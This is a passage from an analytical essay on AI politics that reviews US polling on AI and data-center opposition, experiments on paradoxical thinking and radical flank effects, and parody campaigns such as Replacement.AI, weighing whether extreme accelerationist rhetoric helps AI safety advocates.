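| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| YouGov | Negative view of AI | 34% (2023), just over 50% (2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |
| Annenberg | AI will be bad for the country over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
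| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |

The only large jump in Pew's figure came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were trying a capable chatbot for the first time. E/acc existed by then, but mostly on Twitter. Accelerationists gained most of their political influence over the next three years, yet Pew's figure was 52% at both the start and the end of that period.

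The Gallup series fits the discrediting argument even less well. Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years while accelerationists were gaining power, then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The rise YouGov found is compatible with either explanation, because its two data points are three years apart and don't show what happened in between.

Public anger could have grown even though Pew's line is flat, because someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious now gives the same answer both times. Angry people are the ones who turn up at public meetings.

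### How few people want AI to go faster

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026), the founder of Our World in Data, compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents to check whether the negative results depend on wording. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the margin varied widely. Pew's ratio was more than five to one, while Quinnipiac University found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good and 34% thought the opposite. Strong opinions were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

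Poll questions about the pace of AI development address accelerationism more directly. In a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Other polls found even fewer people who thought AI was moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May, and three weeks later 1% said AI was moving too slowly.

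These tiny shares somewhat understate support for accelerationists, because between a fifth and a quarter of Americans think the current pace of AI development is about right, and light regulation produced that pace. Even so, the call for unrestrained AI development has a very small base of support, which supports Mowshowitz's 2023 remark that the public would dislike it however it was worded.

The public already preferred caution before the super PACs existed. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that in May 2025, the month the House passed its moratorium, 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The wording is loaded, since few people favor getting things wrong, but the result does show that accelerationists faced a hostile audience before they bought any ads.

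### The collapse in support for data centers

Opinion on data centers has changed far more than opinion on AI. The table shows results from three pollsters that each repeated their own question. The first series is from Heatmap Pro, which tracks local opposition to energy and data center projects. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports its results for September 2025 and June 2026, Futurism reports the February result, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the August result. The second series is from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

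| Pollster | Where the data center would be | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Near the respondent's home | 42% (September 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (June 2026), 75% (August 2026) |
| Change Research | Anywhere in the country | 14% (March 2025), 42% (December 2025), 53% (April 2026) |
| Change Research | In the respondent's area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
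| Annenberg | In the respondent's area | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |

In Heatmap's first poll, supporters outnumbered opponents 43% to 42%. Less than a year later, only a small minority supported a project nearby. In Change Research's polling, support for building data centers anywhere in the United States also fell, from 65% to about 36% in thirteen months. The usual explanation, that people want data centers built but not near them, accounts for the higher local opposition but not for this national decline.

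Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

The level of opposition depends on how pollsters ask. Gallup offered no neutral answer, while Annenberg offered one that a quarter of respondents chose. A poll by America Is All In (2026), a climate campaign group, put local opposition at only 44%, with 22% not sure. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November, also reported opposition well below Heatmap's figure. These differences don't undermine the trend, because each of the three pollsters in the table recorded a steep rise without changing its question.

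Local governments have acted on public opposition to data centers. A Caltech report cites Heatmap's count of 25 data center projects that fell through in 2025, up from six in 2024. It lists local moratoria in both heavily Democratic places, such as DeKalb County, Georgia, and heavily Republican ones, such as Oldham County, Kentucky. In the first quarter of 2026, opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) quotes that count and adds that the number of organized opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

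### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents of data centers to say in their own words why they opposed them. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share worried about costs, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

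In April, Change Research tested whether mentioning AI changes opposition to data centers. One version of its question described data centers as powering technologies such as artificial intelligence, and the other said only that they store information and process data. Opposition to data centers nationally was 55% with the AI wording and 51% without it, while opposition to data centers nearby was almost the same in both versions.

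In Annenberg's survey, too, heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%).

Pollsters disagree about which local harm matters most. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% favored a local data center, falling to 23% if it added $5 to the monthly energy bill and 12% if it added $50. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which many people cared more about effects on community life than about power bills. Pew's figures give the second view some support. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that between January and August 2026, the share calling data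 centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, while the share saying the same about nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%.

According to Platformer, fear of job losses is a main source of the opposition. Gallup's survey answers offer little support for this in the case of data centers, but jobs and distrust weigh heavily on opinion of AI in general. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. AI is now also raising prices for people who live far from any data center, because data centers are buying so many memory chips that Apple has raised some laptop and tablet prices by as much as 25%.

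The reasons Gallup lists don't include accelerationist leaders or slogans, although people could have named them in response to its open-ended question. The Institute for Family Studies did test public reaction to accelerationists' own words, and people split about evenly on Andreessen's. An AP-NORC poll found that 67% disapproved of how Trump, who shares much of the accelerationists' program, was handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that Trump was going to let companies "do whatever they want". Her reaction is exactly what the discrediting argument predicts, but many Americans disapprove of nearly everything Trump does, so the 67% figure cannot show how many people share her reaction.

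Accelerationists may have provoked more opposition to data centers through their policies than through their rhetoric. The Trump administration made building data centers a priority, and officials sped up permits in several states. If that brought construction to more towns, accelerationism helped create its own opposition. But residents were reacting to the buildings, and they would have been just as annoyed if an administration with milder rhetoric had approved the same projects. Companies also had their own commercial reasons to build.

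### Does the anger reach safety rules?

Annenberg's two surveys offer the best test of whether opposition to data centers increases support for moderate AI safety proposals. In about four months, local opposition rose by 12 points, the largest change on any AI question. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. Four months is a short time, but if anger at data centers easily turned into support for AI regulation, some increase should have appeared by then.

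Safety advocates already had plenty of public support. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had regulated it too little, according to ScienceBlog.

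Turning that support into law is harder than blocking a data center. A county board can refuse a building permit, but it can't send auditors into an AI company. Someone who wants developers to report incidents has to persuade a state legislature or Congress, which have many other issues to deal with. This helps explain why more than 530 local governments restricted data centers while three states passed laws on the most advanced models.

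AI companies can address most complaints about data centers without making AI any safer. In a poll by the campaign group Climate Power (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, 2026), voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. Technology companies have started offering to cover increases in electricity rates. A company could cover its neighbors' higher bills, buy solar power and choose a quieter site while still releasing models it had barely tested.

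### Should safety advocates welcome hostility to AI?

Some safety advocates want to encourage public hostility to AI even when it has little to do with catastrophic risk. They expect it to help in three ways. First, it makes it easier for influential people to act, as angry journalism about monopolies did for Theodore Roosevelt when he broke up the trusts. Employees are also more likely to expose a dangerous project if they expect the public to be grateful. Second, companies try to appease a hostile public. Their promises are often hollow, but activists and investors can hold them to those promises. ExxonMobil began publishing reports on climate risk in 2018, after years of pressure from investors. Third, hostility slows down plans that the public opposes. Public anger helped save Obamacare from repeal, and a company that expects trouble from voters may be more careful even if no bill passes.

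The third effect has the most support in recent AI politics, since broad opposition helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. But public anger is much better at stopping things than at starting them, as proponents of the argument acknowledge. It can help defend California's safety law against preemption but is much less useful for passing a federal safety law. Appeasement by companies has a similar limit, because they respond to the complaints people make and have so far mostly offered to pay for electricity.

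Transformer makes a case for a broader coalition. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, since people can worry about extinction and still worry more about their jobs. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centers. He says Congress will act on AI one way or another, and the groups that organize will shape what it does.

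Leicht replies that such an alliance would abandon the risk that safety advocates care about most. Causes that draw crowds, such as data center moratoria, don't necessarily make good policy, and he thinks a badly run popular movement could waste safety advocates' two assets, their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The record on data centers so far supports Leicht, since public opposition has led to restrictions on buildings rather than on AI development.

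Those restrictions might still slow AI down. Axios quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who call public resistance "a binding constraint", particularly on data centers. Someone who wants a pause may see fewer computers as a gain in itself. A moderate safety proposal, however, is meant to make developers test their models and report on them more carefully, and a shortage of computers gives a company no extra reason to publish a safety plan. Local bans may also just move construction to a county that allows it.

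People can also oppose AI for reasons that weaken support for safety rules. Many critics think that talk of superintelligence is marketing by AI companies, and anyone who believes this has no reason to want audits for catastrophic risk. Others distrust whoever would enforce the rules. According to Brookings, people broadly support regulating AI but don't trust either technology companies or governments to do it well on their own. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly. People who distrust both AI companies and those who would audit them may prefer a ban.

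Opposition to data centers is also more common among Democrats. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July 2026 poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Support for keeping AI under human control has no such partisan gap, and Republicans helped pass the audit law in Illinois. If safety advocates tie their proposals to the fight over data centers, they could give some of those Republicans a reason to vote no.

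## Exaggerated arguments and satire as persuasion

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of what accelerationists say from the effects of power bills, job losses and noisy data centers, because researchers decide who reads an extreme argument. For more than a decade, psychologists have tested a technique called paradoxical thinking, which exaggerates a view to the point of absurdity to make people who lean toward it move away from it. Most of this work concerns Israelis' views of Palestinians and refugees rather than AI. But it bears directly on the second link in the discrediting argument, because it tests whether a crude version of a position makes people like the position less.

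### Agreeing with people until they object

Persuaders usually contradict their audience, and people with strong opinions usually resist. Paradoxical thinking instead exaggerates the view the audience already holds. *The paradoxical brain*, a brain-imaging study, contrasts the two approaches with questions for hawkish Israelis. An ordinary persuader might ask why the Israeli army often acts immorally, while a researcher using paradoxical thinking asks why it is an absolute fact, beyond all question, that the army is the most moral in the world. According to the study, this exaggeration can shock listeners and make them doubt their own view.

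The psychologist Boaz Hameiri developed the technique with colleagues in Israel. In *Paradoxical Thinking*, Yount describes a question he put to people who thought Palestinians had no interest in peace. He asked them why annihilating Israel was Palestinians' only real goal, more important to them than food or health. To answer, people have to defend something they probably don't believe, and some then reconsider their original, milder belief.

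In a version for AI, a speaker might ask someone who thinks safety rules slow down useful products why a company should spend even a week checking whether its new model can help build a biological weapon. The listener might decide that some checks are worth a week.

*The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'* (Hameiri, Idan and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect with social judgment theory, which dates from 1961. On any issue, a person finds some positions acceptable and others objectionable, and has no firm view of the rest. A message close to the acceptable positions draws the person toward it, while one well inside the objectionable range pushes them away. People who care deeply about an issue object to many positions and dismiss most opposing arguments without thinking about them. But they do think about an exaggerated version of their own view, because it seems to come from their side,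 and they may then move away from it to avoid resembling the people who hold it.

The theory therefore allows for both reactions that people predict to accelerationists. A statement slightly bolder than what a listener already believes should persuade them, as the Overton window suggests, while a much bolder one should repel them.

### Two campaigns in Israel

Hameiri, Porat and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, tried the technique in the months before Israel's 2013 election. They recruited more than 150 Israelis, according to SBS's *To change attitudes, don't argue — agree, extremely*. Half repeatedly watched video clips arguing that Israel should continue its conflict with the Palestinians, for example so that Israelis could keep feeling moral. The other half watched television commercials.

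The clips made people angry, but viewers reported being almost 30% more willing to reconsider their position than the comparison group. They also expressed more conciliatory attitudes, especially those in the political center or on the right, and more of them said they had voted for parties that favored a peaceful settlement. The difference in attitudes remained a year later.

That is a remarkable result for short videos, although the votes were self-reported and each group had only about 75 people. Some viewers also took the clips at face value and adopted the extreme message. Eran Halperin, one of the researchers, also thought the method would be hard to use outside a study, where nobody would make people watch more than one or two videos that upset them.

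The team's next experiment, *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* (2016), partly solved this by bringing the campaign to people where they lived. For six weeks in the fall of 2015, the researchers filled a largely right-wing and religious town of about 25,000 people with billboards, posters, balloons, T-shirts and 4,000 brochures. They also ran five 20-second clips online. MindBlog's *Paradoxical thinking intervention can moderate attitudes in violent times* (2016) reproduces the texts, whose argument is that Israelis need the conflict because without it they would have no heroes, no great army and no unity. The brochure included the question of how neighbors would ever feel united without an enemy to gather them in the stairwell when the siren sounded.

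The researchers surveyed 215 residents before and after the campaign, along with 320 similar people living elsewhere, without telling either group that the survey was connected to the campaign. A wave of knife attacks began during the campaign, which should have hardened opinion. Yet hawkish residents became less attached to beliefs that support the conflict. Compared with hawks elsewhere, they also expressed less support for aggressive policies and more for conciliatory ones. In *Can Paradoxical Thinking Promote Peace?*, Jacobs found the results hopeful but noted that the study was fairly small.

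Only one town received the campaign, so even a larger survey could not rule out that something else that happened there that fall caused the change. The campaign was also very intense. An advocacy group would need more than 50 million brochures to hand them out at the same rate across the United States.

### Rejecting the tone and keeping the policy

The 2020 experiment tested how extreme a message can be before it stops working. Hameiri and his colleagues first had 787 Israeli Jews read a newspaper editorial in favor of health care for asylum seekers. A week later they invited back those who had disagreed with it, and the analysis included 201 of them. Each read one of four versions of a reply, supposedly by a right-wing member of parliament, that argued for denying the care and expelling the asylum seekers. The versions ranged from a mild claim that taking them in could harm the economy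 to an extreme one that called them a cancer and referred to Nazi Germany.

The third version, which was extreme but not the most extreme, worked best. Its readers gave an average rating of 11.2 out of 100 for how much it had made them rethink their views, compared with 6.0 for readers of the second version. The effect came from people who saw the issue as a moral one, while the others responded about equally to all four texts. Even 11.2 is low, and it measures how much people said they had reconsidered, not whether they changed sides.

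In comments written afterward, many readers of the harshest version objected to its language but still agreed with its message.

| Version of the reply | How extreme and absurd test readers found it (1 to 10) | Commenters who agreed with the message but not its coarse tone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 5% |
| Second | 5.7 | 7% |
| Third | 7.1 | 20% |
| Fourth | 8.3 | 43% |

One woman who read the third version complained that its writer had no compassion. She still thought most of the asylum seekers should leave, but said that some faced real persecution and that the state should find a solution for them. So an extreme text can lead a reader to a more careful position, or just to a politer version of the same one. The mockery of Andreessen's manifesto seems to have had the second effect.

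### Three experiments on prostitution

Daniella Yaffe, Omer Kochav and Uri Lifshin (2026) tried paradoxical thinking on a moral question. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes their experiments in detail. The researchers recruited people on Reddit and gave each of them a short article about prostitution. The articles contained the same facts, including reports of psychological harm, and differed only in their conclusions. In the moderate pro-prostitution version, the conclusion was that prostitution should be allowed because it gives women easy money. In the extreme version, it was that prostitution should continue because men enjoy it and benefit from it. In the negative version, it was that prostitution should end because of the harm. The neutral version had no conclusion.

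| Sample | Texts compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 231 adults from several countries | Moderate, extreme, negative, neutral | Readers of the moderate text viewed prostitution less favorably than readers of the negative or neutral text; the extreme text made no reliable difference |
| 103 Hebrew-speaking Israelis | Moderate, extreme, negative | Readers of the extreme text viewed prostitution least favorably |
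| 97 adults | Extreme, negative | Among readers of the extreme text, those who disagreed with it most viewed prostitution least favorably |

This comes closer to the discrediting argument than the Israeli campaigns do, because Yaffe and her colleagues did not select people who already leaned toward the view they exaggerated. Their readers liked something less after reading a bad argument for it. In two samples, a bad argument for prostitution turned people against it more than a straightforward argument against it did.

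But the text that worked in the first sample unexpectedly failed in the second. Lifshin said it was surprising how many people accepted the argument about easy money. Andreessen's words likewise split Americans about evenly in the Institute for Family Studies survey, so a statement that one audience finds outrageous can seem like common sense to another.

The exaggerated text had an even weaker effect on willingness to act. In the first two experiments, reading it made no clear difference to how many people would sign a petition to make prostitution illegal. The researchers found only an indirect effect, in which the text lowered people's opinion of prostitution and people with a lower opinion of it were more willing to sign. Similarly, reckless accelerationism might make people dislike accelerationists without leading them to ask a legislator for a safety law.

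The third experiment can't quite show that disagreement with the absurd text causes the change, which was its purpose. The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how much each reader disagreed, and people who already disliked prostitution would naturally disagree more with an article defending it.

The groups were also small, with about 34 people per text in the Israeli sample if it was split evenly. Excluding the many participants who failed attention checks may make the technique look more effective than it would be in public, where people skim. It could also distort the comparison between texts if one made more people stop reading carefully than another.

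Lifshin warned that a message that is too mild or too exaggerated for its audience "may reinforce rather than undermine the target attitude". He wanted researchers to test any such message before using it. Accelerationists don't test whether their statements will put people off accelerationism.

### Wind farms and immigration

The experiment closest to AI policy had the opposite of its intended effect. In *A paradoxical thinking approach to reduce resistance against climate policy*, Winter and Knab (2025) tried to weaken belief in conspiracy theories about wind farms. They asked some people eight leading questions, such as why the government deliberately hides information that would undermine the case for wind energy, and asked others neutral questions on the same subjects.

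People inclined to believe in conspiracies were less supportive of wind farm policy and more willing to protest after the leading questions than after the neutral ones. People not inclined to believe in them were less open to opposing views after the leading questions. The differences were gone a week later, and Winter and Knab caution that the neutral questions may have improved attitudes, rather than the leading ones worsening them. Still, nothing in the result suggests that the exaggeration helped, and people who suspect a cover-up may have found the questions reasonable.

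A master's thesis, *An EU Paradoxical Thinking Intervention to Affect Non-EU Immigration Attitudes*, also found that exaggerated questions worked no better than supportive ones. Its 286 participants answered questions that either leaned sharply against immigrants or supported immigration. However, few participants strongly opposed immigration, and the technique is intended for people who do.

Few Americans want AI to develop faster, so there are few supporters of speed for an exaggerated case to dissuade. In an experiment by Hameiri, Nabet and colleagues, reported in *Paradoxical Thinking as a Conflict-Resolution Intervention*, exaggeration worked on right-wing Israelis, but ordinary counterarguments worked better on centrists. If AI is similar, most voters would respond better to a plain explanation of why developers need outside audits than to watching someone deny that they do.

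The people most likely to moderate their position after seeing it exaggerated are those who already favor light regulation, such as engineers, investors and some Republican legislators. They are few but influential, so a small shift among them could matter more than a large shift among voters. But they may moderate only slightly. A senator embarrassed by "no rules ever" could switch to "no rules until we know more" and still vote against a safety bill.

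### Replacement.AI

In the fall of 2025, billboards for a company called Replacement.AI appeared in San Francisco and New York's Times Square. One, above a bar in San Francisco, showed robot arms reaching from under a child's bed. It read, "AI does your daughter's homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her", according to SFist. Another thanked artists for donating their life's work to the company's AI and added that their generosity had gone "uncompensated lmao".

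The company was a parody. Its website called humans "no longer necessary" and advertised HUMBERT, a children's chatbot named after the narrator of *Lolita*. Its social media account joked that users had made a "pinky promise" not to build biological weapons with its model. The people behind the company stayed anonymous, so the public doesn't know who paid for the billboards.

The parody site Replacement.AI also asked visitors to press their representatives for stricter AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers*. Broke-Ass Stuart's *The AI Billboard Wars in San Francisco* reports that the site used a language model to help them write. A real accelerationist's outburst offers no such help, and the discrediting argument assumes that disgusted people will find a moderate safety proposal on their own.

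Hoodline (2025) reports that many people online took the satirical billboards for a serious pitch until others pointed out the exaggerated copy. Landymore, in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*, says many Reddit users made the same mistake and doesn't blame them, since real AI companies' billboards were nearly as outrageous. In Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh*, one Redditor complains that nobody recognized the satire. These impressions come from comment threads, which overrepresent people with something to say, and nobody seems to have counted how many viewers were fooled.

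No one seems to have measured whether the campaign changed opinions, or published how many people used the form. The campaign clearly got attention and provoked disgust, which are the first two steps in the discrediting argument, but we don't know whether it made anyone more supportive of a safety law.

A later parody had better audience figures but a narrower purpose. In June 2026 the comedians Harris Alterman and Dave Ross put up ads for ten invented technology companies in the New York subway, including one for "cutlery.ai" that read, "What if forks were spoons?" Their video drew 5 million views and more than 250,000 likes, according to Li (2026), in *Fake AI ads in the West 4th Street subway station unite commuters*. Alterman said that AI ads made him confused and angry and that he wanted to know whether other people felt the same. The likes suggest that many did, but they don't show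 whether the ads changed anyone's mind, and people can dislike silly advertising without wanting incident reports.

### "Stop Hiring Humans"

One real campaign that made Replacement.AI believable came from Artisan, a startup that sells "AI employees" to businesses. Its billboards told companies to "Stop Hiring Humans". Creative Bloq's *'Anti-human' pro-AI billboards spark public outrage* describes them as so provocative that they bordered on parody, and suggests that their only purpose was to cause outrage.

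The billboards did provoke outrage. Reddit commenters who saw a picture of one in Times Square wanted to tear it down or vandalize it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*, whose headline also mentions death threats. The company itself employed 35 humans and was looking for 22 more, some of them in sales. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, admitted that this was ironic and said the slogan was mostly a way to get attention.

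Artisan thus shows how a company can survive being widely hated. Most of the people who wanted to tear down its billboards don't buy sales software. Gazetteer SF argues that startups often use such ads to show investors that they know how to get publicity. Accelerationists may be in a similar position when they offend voters but impress donors. But the hiring plans don't prove that the billboards brought in customers, because a startup can also hire with investors' money. No survey seems to have compared the views of people who saw the billboards with those of people who didn't, so their effect on public opinion is also uncertain.

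### How Colbert's audiences understood him

From 2005 to 2014 the comedian Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative commentator on *The Colbert Report*, a television show that mocked such commentators. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam studied how 332 people understood him. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but liberals were more likely to say he was being satirical, while conservatives were more likely to say he only pretended to joke and meant what he said.

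Both groups tended to see a man who agreed with them. Satire states the view it attacks, so viewers who hold that view can enjoy the show without noticing the attack. These viewers are also the people whose minds paradoxical thinking is supposed to change. Petillo had a milder version of this problem when some readers agreed with parts of his April Fools' essay.

Most of the people whom Replacement.AI fooled seem to have already disliked the AI industry, and they believed the billboards because the billboards confirmed what they thought of it. Their anger may have helped AI safety a little, but it was partly directed at a company that did not exist. An accelerationist who saw the same billboard might have laughed at it as bold marketing, much as Colbert's conservative viewers laughed along with him.

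### The ethics of posing as an accelerationist

A safety advocate who poses as an accelerationist would be using this kind of exaggeration without admitting it. Even the research on paradoxical thinking raises ethical doubts, because the method depends on people not knowing the message's purpose. Gavriel Salomon, a psychologist who took no part in the 2014 study, told the Los Angeles Times in a report republished by SBS, "We are not supposed to fool participants", though he considered the question open. Halperin accepted that people might call the technique propaganda, but said everyone agrees that reducing violence is a good cause.

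That defense is much weaker for AI policy, where people disagree about which cause is good. Andreessen thinks slowing AI down kills people, so he could defend a deception against safety advocates on the same grounds. So could whoever ran the fake AI-critic accounts linked to Build American AI. A safety advocate who objected to those accounts but posed as an accelerationist would have to explain why only their side may lie.

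Open parody is easier to defend. Alterman and Ross put their names to their ads, and a commuter who learned that the companies were invented would enjoy the joke more. Replacement.AI is a harder case because its makers hid their identities and some people believed the billboards for a while. But anyone who visited the website could see that it was satire and what its makers wanted visitors to do. The makers gained nothing by keeping visitors fooled, whereas a poser's plan fails as soon as the audience finds out. Their anonymity is still a drawback, because people they asked to contact their representatives could not tell whose campaign they were joining.

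The longer a pose lasts, the more likely it is to be exposed, and changing the law takes a long time. Suppose a pose has a 5% chance of being exposed each month. Over the two years of a Congress, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If exposure eliminates the benefit, the pose is worth attempting only if the gain from staying secret is at least 2.4 times the damage from being caught. A pose involving several people would probably be exposed sooner.

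The damage could be severe because safety advocates ask the public to believe warnings that most people cannot check, and because they want laws that force AI companies to be honest about risks. Artisan's chief executive could admit that he didn't mean his slogan, because his customers only need the software to work. A safety organization caught inventing an opponent would lose much of the credibility that Leicht counts among the movement's main assets, and so would organizations that took no part in the deception.

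Exposure would also make the evidence behind the discrediting argument less credible. Once people knew that safety advocates had faked one reckless accelerationist, real accelerationists could dismiss their own most damaging statements as fakes, and reporters would have reason to doubt every anonymous account. Even an undiscovered pose would mislead journalists, pollsters and other safety advocates about how many people hold the view. Advocates can avoid these problems by using their own names and quoting real accelerationists accurately, although paying to promote real extremists raises other problems.

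## Radical activists and support for moderate groups

Researchers have also tested how extreme activists affect support for moderates on their own side, which is known as the radical flank effect. Accelerationists oppose the safety movement, so this research can't settle whether they help it. But the effect is the best-studied case of an extreme making something milder look reasonable, which the discrediting argument depends on. AI safety also has its own radicals, who may help or hurt moderate safety proposals.

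### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, published the best-known early study in 1984. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he examined donations to seven major American civil rights organizations during the 1950s and 1960s. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, says he found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP, and that there was no "white backlash" against Black radicals.

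Social Change Lab's example of a radical organization is the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led, though few people would call it radical today. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* classifies a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders consider its goals, language and tactics, so a group's label can change even if the group stays the same.

Donation records can't show why people gave. The years when radicals were most active were also years of televised police violence and major civil rights bills, which would have brought in money anyway. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that moderates' success can also cause radicalism, since a group that is losing the public's attention to a moderate rival may turn to radical tactics to win it back.

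### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and his colleagues avoided these problems with two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. Then everyone read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

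Radical tactics by the other group raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from those who had read about the radical tactics and one from those who hadn't, the first would rate the moderate group higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect.

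Radical demands did not reliably change support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

The researchers think the moderate group gained support because it seemed less radical next to people who throw stones, which made participants feel they had more in common with it. They measured these perceptions but didn't manipulate them, so some participants may have felt closer to the group because they already supported it.

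In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

Simpson and his colleagues acknowledge that the design also favored a contrast, because participants read about both groups within minutes. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that in everyday life people may read about a single protest with no moderate group to compare it with. They also note that saying one supports a group is easier than giving up money for it.

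### A larger effect that failed to replicate

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found a much larger effect in one of two experiments. They had 485 people in Britain read a made-up news article about protests against a university that was cutting back on sustainable catering. In one version, the main protest group and a second group were both peaceful. In the other, members of the second group harassed people who wouldn't sign a petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. The second group's violence raised support for the main group from 3.36 to 4.12 on a 7-point scale, or by 0.50 standard deviations.

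In the other experiment, 455 Americans read about opponents of fracking, and support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant. People who sympathized with environmental causes did support the peaceful group more when it appeared alongside a violent one, but the researchers couldn't confirm that sympathizers reacted differently from everyone else. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* suggests that the result may have been weaker because the two groups in the fracking article had once belonged to a single movement, leading readers to hold the violence against both.

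*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.38. That range excludes the original 0.50 but includes the 0.14 that Simpson and his colleagues found, so there may still be a small effect.

How moderates respond to radicals also seems to matter. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them.

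### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. To look for the effect outside an experiment, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people just before and just after the campaign.

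Over those two weeks, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's early write-up. But a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time and could have caused the rise. The researchers therefore checked whether support for Friends of the Earth had risen more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It had risen slightly more, by 0.09 points for each one-point increase in awareness.

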